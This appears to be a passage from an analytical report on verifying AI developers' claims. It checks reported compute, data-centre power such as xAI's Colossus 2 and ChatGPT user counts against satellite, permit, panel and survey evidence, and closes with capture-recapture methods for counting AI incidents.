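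Comparing OpenAI's reported capacity with its reported spending is a fairly useful check, because a company might exaggerate its capacity to impress customers and rivals but has little reason to exaggerate its costs to investors. If OpenAI had inflated only its capacity, the two figures might not have matched. The comparison could not reveal an error that affected both figures in proportion, such as counting capacity that OpenAI had paid for but could not yet use.

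Evidence from suppliers would be more independent. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. But Nvidia could have written the same sentence about a company with 1 million or 2 million H100-equivalents, so it hardly helps in choosing between those figures. It would be more useful if Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, OpenAI's main cloud suppliers, disclosed how much capacity they provided.

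Even if the two inputs were fully independent, the check would be weak. Suppose the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The 90% intervals then correspond to standard deviations of about 0.17 and 0.23 on the logarithmic scale, and the gap between the estimates has a standard deviation of

√(0.17² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.28

Multiplying by 3.29 to find the smallest detectable misstatement gives about 0.94. Since e^0.94 is about 2.5, the check would reliably catch an overstatement by OpenAI only if the company had claimed at least 2.5 times its real capacity.

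| OpenAI's claim as a multiple of its real capacity | Chance that the check raises an alarm | How many times likelier the observed match is if the claim is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 2 |
| 2 | 79% | 12 |
| 2.5 | 95% | about 110 |

The close match was partly luck. Even if both medians were right on average, two estimates this uncertain would come within 6% of each other only about one time in six. At the end of 2024, the power method gave 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gave 506,000, a difference of 32%. That gap is only about 0.8 standard deviations, so it isn't evidence of a misstatement. It is also the opposite of what an exaggeration would produce, because the spending implied more capacity than OpenAI had disclosed.

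### Anthropic and the other developers

The evidence on Anthropic's computing power conflicts. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 75% of its own. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo, while warning that it may be biased, and estimates Anthropic's computing power at 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

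Bias doesn't obviously explain the gap. A company describing a rival to its own investors would be more likely to make the rival look small, and if OpenAI did so, Anthropic's real share was higher than 75%.

Price and timing could account for much of the difference. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily from its reported $2.5 billion in 2024, it reached about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At the $1.70 an hour implied for OpenAI, Anthropic could rent about 720,000 H100-equivalents with that budget. To rent 1.19 million, it would have to pay about $1.03 an hour, roughly 40% less. That is possible because much of its fleet is cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. A smaller discount would suffice if its capacity grew mostly late in the year. Differences in accounting may also contribute.

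A third source supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One was built for Anthropic, and the other probably was too. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. The spending-based estimate of 720,000 leaves little capacity for those chips, though Anthropic's spending could have covered more if it paid less per chip than OpenAI. The campus estimate does not depend on OpenAI's memo, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's computing power than the closely matching figures are about OpenAI's.

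For the other developers, guesswork plays a larger part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
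| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Data-centre estimates and company statements |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because it mostly used two large sites that its owner had published a good deal about. It is unclear how much that precision depends on the company's own information. The main problem for DeepMind and Meta's lab is that outsiders can estimate how many chips each parent company owns but not how it divides them among AI research, advertising and other work.

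The figure also depends on how "used" is defined. Microsoft, for instance, has run OpenAI's models for its own customers on computers that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI says that how it counts such arrangements could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by about 10% to 25%. It also counts rented chips as used even when they are idle.

### Satellite images and permits

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate their capacity without asking the developer. In its data-centre research, Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and local records, then counts the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling limits how many chips can run. A statistical model, which draws on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size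 of its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power of the computing equipment and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of water through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW. Where the reference value was less direct, the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had partly tuned the model to the reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. It gives an 80% chance that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, a single estimate would reliably show that a company had overstated its capacity only if the company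 claimed at least about 2.4 times the real figure.

Permits are a useful check on images because their errors have different causes. Local authorities usually require a permit for diesel backup generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, although some of the largest AI data centres have much less. Permits also describe plans, which may change, while images show what is already there. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates from company reports and its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

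A wrong estimate is easiest to spot when it is clearly unrealistic. The cooling model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. If the same mistake had produced a believable figure, they might not have looked for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests company announcements in two case studies. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still seemed incomplete in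 August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

The other case was Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists reports cooling-based estimates of about 200 to 500 MW and calls them consistent with the published 300 MW, but they would be equally consistent with 250 or 450 MW. The estimates were also Epoch AI's, and the study's author had worked on that project, so the study is not an independent check of the method.

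The images gave much stronger evidence about the site's gas turbines. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and an image from October showed 12. Turbines are easy to count, and the permits stated a number, so observers could compare the two directly.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

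On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI published a satellite image and said that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that the visible equipment could handle about 350 MW.

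A claim of 1 GW is nearly three times what 350 MW of cooling can support. One satellite estimate can reliably detect a discrepancy this large, because it exceeds a factor of 2.4. The cooling model could still have been wrong, or the analysts could have missed some equipment, so another kind of evidence was important.

That evidence came from figures on the power supply, which a mistake about fans would not affect. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the site still had no electricity from the local utility in May 2026 and got all its power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. In a letter to Musk, the US congressman Frank Pallone wrote that there were at least 27 turbines there in early January and at least 60 by June (Pallone, 2026). Cleanview estimated that 59 turbines could generate 1.3 GW in mid-May, or about 22 MW each. At that average, 27 turbines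 would have supplied about 0.6 GW in January. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* put the January capacity lower still, at 0.4 GW.

A second count of the cooling equipment added little. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers in August 2025, enough for about 200 MW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 in September. The agreement makes a counting mistake unlikely, but it doesn't check the conversion from chillers to megawatts, which both sets of analysts did in much the same way.

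xAI does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. SpaceX, which has since acquired it, repeated in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, that xAI was the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster. The same filing says that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provide approximately 1.0 GW. If the two sites together had only about 1 GW months later, Colossus 2 can't have had 1 GW by itself in January. Here a consistency check was enough to expose a contradiction.

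The filing also gave chip counts and power for each stage of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI used them to revise its history of the site. It now estimates 239 MW of IT power in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

| Date in 2026 | Company's figure | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 GW at Colossus 2 | 0.24 GW at Colossus 2 |
| End of March | 1.0 GW at both sites | 0.83 GW at both sites in early April |
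| End of June | 1.4 GW in total | 1.29 GW at both sites in mid-June |

The totals for both sites include 340 MW for Colossus 1, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) calls the 1.4 GW figure "nameplate compute". The company's quarterly report defines this as the number of installed GPUs (AI chips) times the power each one draws, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026). A chip can count towards that total before it has enough electricity or cooling to run, which may explain why the company's figures are somewhat higher.

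The closer agreement since March is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outside estimates now depend partly on the company's own numbers. Cooling and power still provide some independent support. For June, Epoch AI found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW.

Epoch AI's forecasts were also too optimistic. Its *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026, and Epoch AI moved the date to May after Musk's announcement. Total facility power includes cooling and other equipment, so the site probably passed 1 GW by that measure by June. Its IT power was still about 946 MW in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Whether a site has reached "a gigawatt" can therefore depend on which kind of power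 people mean, but Colossus 2 was well short by either measure in January.

### Measuring a training run from outside the software

Satellite images cannot show how many operations went into a particular model. An inspector with access to the hardware might be able to estimate the number without seeing the developer's code or data. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried this on a computer with two Nvidia V100 chips, which developers once used to train leading models.

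The researcher recorded three signals: the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them. The first estimator was a simple energy budget:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for memory − energy for data transfer − overhead) / energy per operation

The researcher ran 88 small training jobs with different model sizes and settings, ten times each. The researcher used two-thirds of the jobs to fit the constants in the formula and the rest to test it against an exact count from software, then repeated the fitting and testing with 200 random divisions of the jobs.

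| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Energy budget with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Energy budget with power alone | 12.9% |
| Neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

Adding two signals made the simple formula worse, probably for the same reason that estimating weights can make forecast combinations worse. The neural network also used the length of each job and ratios between the signals, and it did better than power alone. This suggests the extra signals may have been useful in a way the simple formula could not capture, although the network's flexibility may account for some of the gain.

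The median error of 10.4% is well within the 30% that the Commission's guidelines allow, but half the jobs had errors above 10.4%. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 15%, and a training run would have to be about 1.7 times its reported size for the check to reliably detect the underreporting. Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%.

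It is also uncertain how well the method would work in practice. The jobs ran on two chips and used random data, and the researcher fitted and tested the estimator on the same machine. A large training run uses thousands of newer chips, and an inspector might not have a set of known jobs to calibrate the estimator for them. An unusual model design could cause a systematic error.

### Finding compute that nobody has declared

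A training run can exceed the legal thresholds and still be much too small to find from space. About 3,200 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and would need about 5 MW. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take about 32,000 chips and 47 MW. Epoch AI warns that it may miss data centres below 100 MW, and some of Amazon's larger buildings have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside.

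Inspectors could instead compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number at known sites. Epoch AI makes a rough version of this comparison to check how complete its list of sites is. In December 2026, it estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the remainder is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide, but the uncertainty is far larger than the capacity used by any single training run.

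An international agreement would need better evidence, because a state that broke it would try to avoid detection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, and that there is no large undeclared use, whether at known data centres or hidden ones. The proposal is limited to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It describes six layers of verification:

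| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they run | Inspectors may not be able to trust the suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Technical problems remain unsolved |
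| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Whistleblowing and interviews could start fairly soon, but the hardware layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve many technical problems.

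Some of the layers could fail for the same reason, even though they work differently. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence from informants all depend on people who know about a violation, so a government could defeat all three by limiting a secret project to a small, loyal group. Intercepted communications might still reveal the project.

The hardware layers could also share faults. Network taps and sensors can monitor only the chips they are attached to, and security features help only if inspectors can obtain the chips' records, so a hidden data centre might escape all three. Taps and sensors may also send their data to the same trusted computer cluster for analysis, and a flaw in that cluster could affect both. A supplier who secretly altered the chips could also have helped make the monitoring devices.

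Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the failures are independent, all six will miss it about 0.07% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a common fault that defeats every layer, they will all miss it about 5.1% of the time. Improving any one layer would then make almost no difference unless it also made the common fault less likely. If the most likely common fault is a secret site with a loyal staff, records of every advanced chip from the factory onwards would probably help more than another way of monitoring sites that inspectors already know about.

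## Checking an AI developer's reported usage

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Outsiders can compare that figure with surveys and with estimates of web traffic and app use. None of these sources measures quite the same thing as OpenAI, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

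The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the figures that OpenAI has disclosed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026):

| Date | Reported weekly users |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

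### What counts as a weekly user

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives the fullest definition of the user count. The count is based on email logins for people who sign in and browser cookies for people who don't. Someone with a work account and a private account is counted twice, as is someone who uses ChatGPT signed out on a phone and a laptop in the same week. Chatterji and colleagues expect the count to be somewhat higher than the number of people. If one person in ten appeared twice, 1.2 billion users would be about 1.09 billion people.

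The study leaves out business and education plans. But OpenAI's count of more than a billion "active users", announced on 31 July 2026, covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI confirmed a billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself only in August. People who use OpenAI's models inside another company's product may not appear in any of these figures.

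A change of definition can also look like growth. Chatterji and colleagues give almost 350 million signed-in weekly users for November 2024 and more than 700 million users in total for July 2025. If a fifth of the 700 million were signed out, the number of signed-in users would have grown by about 60% instead of doubling.

### Traffic panels and app panels

Similarweb sells estimates of internet traffic, which it extrapolates from a sample of devices. Sensor Tower sells similar estimates for mobile apps. Many publications that seem to offer separate estimates of AI use, including the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, rely on Similarweb, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

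For August 2025, Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's app had 557 million monthly users and its website 489 million unique visitors, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Nobody knows how many people used both, so the total could be anything from 557 million, if every website visitor also used the app, to 1,046 million, if none did.

OpenAI's figure was between 700 and 750 million weekly users at the time. DataReportal uses Similarweb's data to estimate that ChatGPT has about 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly ones, so OpenAI's figure implies 910 to 975 million a month. Similarweb's total matches that only if 15% to 28% of the website's visitors also used the app. If half did, Similarweb's total would be about 800 million, or 12% to 18% below OpenAI's. The gap in actual people could be wider or narrower, because Similarweb counts devices and OpenAI counts logins and cookies.

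The panels also disagree with each other. Sensor Tower estimated a billion monthly app users in May 2026, about 62% more than a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *ChatGPT встановив рекорд*. That implies about 617 million in May 2025, which is more than Similarweb estimated for August 2025, even though ChatGPT grew quickly between those months.

Even one company's data can give very different results depending on whether mobile apps are counted. El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?* cites Similarweb data showing 5.9 billion browser visits to ChatGPT in September 2026, or 56.4% of visits to AI assistants. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that, with mobile apps included, the September total is 61.35 billion and ChatGPT's share for the third quarter is 81.4%. The browser figures alone leave out about nine-tenths of the sessions.

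These sources can still rule out a very large overstatement. If the ratio of 1.3 also holds for app users, Sensor Tower's billion monthly users would be about 770 million weekly users. OpenAI's weekly figure at the time was probably about 950 million, which leaves a plausible 180 million people who used only the website. If the true total had been half of what OpenAI reported, the app alone would have had far more users than the whole service. An overstatement of 10% or 20% would be too small to detect, given the uncertainty about overlap and coverage. Estimates of OpenAI's computing power wouldn't reveal it either, because they set only a loose upper limit on how many people OpenAI can serve.

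### Checking growth instead of the level

A panel with an unknown bias can't establish how many users ChatGPT has, but it may still show how fast the number is growing:

growth factor in the panel = true growth factor × (coverage at the end / coverage at the start)

Coverage is the share of users that the panel captures. Suppose the true number of users rises from 800 million to 1.2 billion. If coverage stays at 70%, the panel's estimates will be 560 million and then 840 million. Both are 30% too low, but the growth of 50% is correct. If coverage falls to 60% by the second estimate, that estimate will be 720 million and growth will appear to be only 29%.

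The bias has to be proportional. If the panel that captures 70% also counts 100 million automated visitors on both dates, its figures become 660 and 940 million, and growth appears to be 42%. The source's definition also has to stay the same. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* notes that Microsoft Copilot's share of traffic jumped when Similarweb began to include Microsoft 365 Chat in its Copilot figure.

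A growth check would also miss an overstatement by OpenAI that stayed at the same percentage throughout.

### Why web traffic fell behind

ChatGPT's reported weekly users roughly tripled between November 2024 and November 2025, while visits to its website grew about 1.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Epoch AI suggests that people had moved from the website to the app, which these traffic figures leave out.

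Other data from Similarweb help test whether the move was large enough. Sessions in AI apps increased fivefold in the year to September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots are now rivaling social networks*. *AI Is Much Bigger* puts mobile apps at 83% of AI sessions worldwide in the last quarter of that year, which leaves 17% for the web. For every 100 sessions at the end of 2025, dividing by the growth rates gives about 17 app sessions and 11 web sessions a year earlier, or 28 in total. Sessions would therefore have grown about 3.6 times, more than enough to fit a tripling of users. The calculation mixes data on ChatGPT with data on all AI services, but it suggests that slow web growth is no reason to doubt OpenAI's figures for that year.

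The next year is harder to explain. Worldwide ChatGPT sessions grew by only 24% in the year to September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, while reported weekly users grew by 50% to 60%. The session data include mobile apps, so a move to those can't explain the gap, although the data omit desktop apps.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
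|---|---|
| New users open ChatGPT less often | Recent sign-ups have fewer sessions each |
| The panel misses new users | The shortfall is largest in countries where the panel has few devices |
| OpenAI's definition has changed | Signed-in users, signed-out users and business users grow at different rates |
| OpenAI overstates its growth | The gap widens when OpenAI has most to gain |

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up earlier consistently sent more messages, so many new users joining at once would lower the average, though use also rose over time within each group. Sensor Tower's estimate also supports it. It counts people instead of sessions, and its growth of 62% in the year to May 2026 is close to the roughly 60% that OpenAI's announcements imply for the same period. This support would be weaker if Sensor Tower had adjusted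 its model to fit OpenAI's announcements. The number of app users may also have grown faster than the total number of users as people left the website.

An outsider could test the panel's coverage by comparing its estimates with the traffic of a website that publishes its own counts by country. If the panel came close in the United States but captured only half the traffic in India, the second explanation would become much more likely. An outsider could test the third explanation only if OpenAI published separate counts of email logins, cookies and business accounts.

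OpenAI has a motive to overstate its usage, because it sells advertising. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, which promotes that business, mentions "more than 1 billion weekly active users". But OpenAI reached a billion about seven months later than it had projected, according to a report summarised in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). The delay counts against outright invention, because a company willing to invent users could have met its target. OpenAI may still have been too generous in what it counted. An auditor could test for that by checking a random sample of the counted accounts for duplicates and automated use.

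### What a US survey can test

Surveys are independent of both OpenAI's logs and traffic panels. Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research polled US registered voters in 2025, and about 35% said they had used ChatGPT in the past week. If the same share held for all roughly 270 million US adults, that would be about 95 million people.

Sampling error is a minor problem here. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October survey of 2,015 adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address. With a sample of that size, a share of 35% has a 90% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, or nearly 5 million people, before allowing for weighting.

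Recall error can be larger. If the true share was 30% and one non-user in fourteen wrongly remembered using ChatGPT within the week, the survey result would be 35%. That would overstate the number of users by more than 13 million, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. The question in the October survey used "past 7 days" instead of "past week", and Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect comparisons with its earlier polls.

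Similarweb's data put ChatGPT's US app users at only about 50 million, according to Salience's *Similarweb 2026 generative AI landscape*. Part of the gap between that figure and 95 million could come from people who use only the website, or from respondents misremembering their use. Asking respondents whether they used the app, the website or both would help to separate these explanations.

Estimating worldwide users from the US figure requires the US share of all users. Similarweb's data attribute 8.8% of the traffic of the largest AI assistants to the United States. Dividing 95 million US users by 8.8% gives 1.08 billion users worldwide, while a share of 12% gives about 790 million, close to what OpenAI reported in late 2025. Either could be right, because the US share of traffic can differ from the US share of users. Using Similarweb's share also means the result is no longer independent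 of Similarweb.

The survey is even less useful for checking recent growth. In the polls that Epoch AI cites, the share of Americans who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% between the summer and November of 2025. Most of ChatGPT's growth was elsewhere, and India already had more than twice as many users as the United States, so a survey of Americans could not have detected it if OpenAI had invented 100 million users in India.

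Claims about the United States are easier to test. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Anthropic's Claude had in the whole country, according to The Decoder. About 9% of American adults live in Texas. If 35% of them used ChatGPT, they would make up about 3% of all US adults. Epoch AI and Ipsos asked about weekly use of Claude in three surveys that spring:

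| Survey dates in 2026 | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4%–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7%–5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4%–5.4% |

Altman's claim was therefore about right in early March, and probably out of date two weeks later.

Careless answers matter for a service this small. The researchers had included a fictitious service, Clarity AI, and removed 25 people from the first survey for claiming to use it or subscribe to it. If they had kept those 25 people, and all of them had also ticked Claude, its share would have been 4.2% instead of 3.0%. Sampling error also matters, because only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude. The first two surveys are compatible with growth of about 10% to 90%. The upward trend over all three was only just statistically significant, and it would not have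 been if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services.

### Who is missing from usage logs

AI developers also publish figures on how people use their products, based on conversation logs. Even if these logs record a company's own users exactly, they may not represent everyone else. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared the occupations that appear in the logs with the US workforce. Computing and mathematical jobs accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, about nine times their 3.4% share of employment. Food preparation jobs accounted for 0.7% of conversations but 8.8% of employment.

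Collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct this. The selection also changes over time, so it would affect a check on growth too. Computing and mathematical work made up 28% of the conversations in Anthropic's first data release, 36% in the third and 32% in the fifth. Yin and Ogut attribute such shifts mainly to changes in who used Claude and for what, because Anthropic launched new products and changed its prices between releases.

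They then tested how much the choice of logs affects research on jobs. Using 13.1 million US census survey records, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, varying only the logs behind the exposure scores. With the earliest consumer release from Anthropic, one standard deviation more exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest release, the fall was 0.22 percentage points. With logs from Anthropic's business customers, more exposure went with a rise in employment, though that result was not statistically significant.

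Yin and Ogut's correction divides each occupation's score by how overrepresented the occupation is in the logs. This reduced the estimated effect by 93% for a measure based on Anthropic's data and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. The correction doesn't account for selection within an occupation. If the accountants who use Claude do different work from those who don't, the reweighted figure will still reflect only the work of those who do.

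OpenAI's figures on work have a similar limitation because they cover only consumer ChatGPT plans. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 27% of messages on those plans in June 2025 were for work, or 716 million of 2,627 million a day. If business customers had sent another 500 million messages a day, all for work, the share would have been 39%. A survey of workers would cover business accounts and people who don't use AI at all, but most such surveys are too small to give reliable figures for individual occupations.

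## Incident counts when every list is incomplete

Outsiders who want to know how often AI systems cause harm have to work with lists of individual incidents, and every list leaves some out. Merging the lists and removing duplicates gives a minimum count but doesn't show how many incidents all the lists missed. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals they could not all catch, estimates that number from the overlap between the lists.

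### Estimating the missing events from the overlap

Suppose one list of accidents has 120 events, another has 90, and 45 events are on both. The second list then includes 45 of the first list's 120 events, or 37.5%. If it includes the same share of all accidents, its 90 events are 37.5% of the total, which must be 240:

total = events on list A × events on list B / events on both lists

The two lists name 165 different events, so 75 accidents are on neither. The calculation assumes that:

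- both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period;
- analysts have correctly matched the events that appear on both;
- being on one list does not change an event's chance of being on the other;
- every event has the same chance of being on a given list (strictly, this need hold for only one of the two).

Matching errors can greatly distort the estimate. If analysts fail to recognise 15 of the 45 shared accidents as the same event, the overlap shrinks to 30 and the estimate rises to 360.

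The independence condition fails when the people who compile one list read the other. In the next table, the true total is still 240 and the lists still contain 120 and 90 events, but the overlap varies.

| Events on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (independent) | 240 | 75 | 75 |
| 60 | 180 | 30 | 90 |
| 80 | 135 | 5 | 110 |

The more the compilers copy, the more complete the lists appear, even though together they name fewer events.

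The estimate is also too low when some accidents are more likely to be listed than others, even if neither list copies from the other. Suppose half of the 240 accidents are severe and half are minor. List A includes 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the minor ones, and list B includes 60% and 15%. The lists still have 120 and 90 accidents, but they now share about 61, mostly severe, and the estimate falls to about 176.

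### Correcting for dependence

If the records give each accident's severity, analysts can estimate the two groups separately, which gives the correct 120 for each. If the records don't give severity but there are enough lists, analysts can use a latent class model to infer such groups from the combinations of lists on which events appear, much as they would infer who is infected from several medical tests.

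Log-linear models instead estimate the dependence between lists directly. Two lists provide only three counts (A alone, B alone and both), and the basic calculation uses all of them. Three lists provide seven. The model writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms, with one for the overall level, one for each list and one for each pair of lists. The estimated number of missing events is then

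(all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Suppose that B's compilers copied from A, so that the two lists share 60 accidents, and that a third list, C, independently includes a third of all accidents. Twenty accidents are on all three lists. Another 40 are only on A, 20 only on B and 30 only on C, while 40 are on A and B but not C, 20 on A and C but not B, and 10 on B and C but not A. The formula gives 60 missing accidents, and adding the 180 listed accidents makes 240. Lists A and B alone would have given an estimated total of 180.

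This works only if A and B depend on each other as strongly among the accidents on C as among those not on C. Nobody can test that from the lists, because the test requires the number of accidents missing from all three.

### Deaths on the Central Mediterranean route

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many migrants died at sea between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman started with the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, a database that notes who reported each incident, and sorted these sources into four lists. UN and other intergovernmental bodies reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, aid groups and other non-governmental organisations 17%, and government authorities 11%.

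The latent class model gives each class of incident its own chance of appearing on each list and its own distribution of deaths. If the chances for one class are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, an incident in that class has a 32% chance of being on no list (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). The mix of classes can change every half-year. The model also draws a number of deaths for each incident it infers to be missing.

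| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal incidents | 1,562 | 2,170–2,952 | 53%–72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922–41,413 | 62%–81% |

The records include a larger share of the deaths than of the incidents because large shipwrecks are easier to learn about. The estimated chance that at least one source reported an incident rises from just over 60% for the smallest incidents to about 75% for larger ones.

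Zens and Sigman repeated the analysis with three, four and five lists and four ways of dividing the period, and nearly all the results fell within or close to the original intervals. But these repetitions all rely on the same database, so they cannot reveal a fault in how its staff collect reports. The lists may still depend on one another within a class, for example when newspapers repeat a coastguard's announcement, which would make the estimated totals too low.

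Staff may also stop noting sources once they have one or two. Zens and Sigman expect this to also lower the estimate of missing incidents, but in the two-list calculation the estimate rises. If 15 of the 45 shared accidents lose their list B label, list B drops to 75 events, the overlap drops to 30, and the estimate rises from 240 to 300. Only the recorded deaths are therefore a safe minimum. Overlaps also can't show how many boats sank without survivors, witnesses or remains, since such boats have almost no chance of reaching any list.

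### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public lists of harm from AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how they differ:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Harms of specified kinds, with potential harms listed separately as hazards |
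| Sourcing | Contributors submit mostly news articles, and human editors review them | Language models classify articles from a news platform |
| Unit | An event, or sometimes a cluster of related events | A group of articles about one event within a rolling four-day window |
| Total in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

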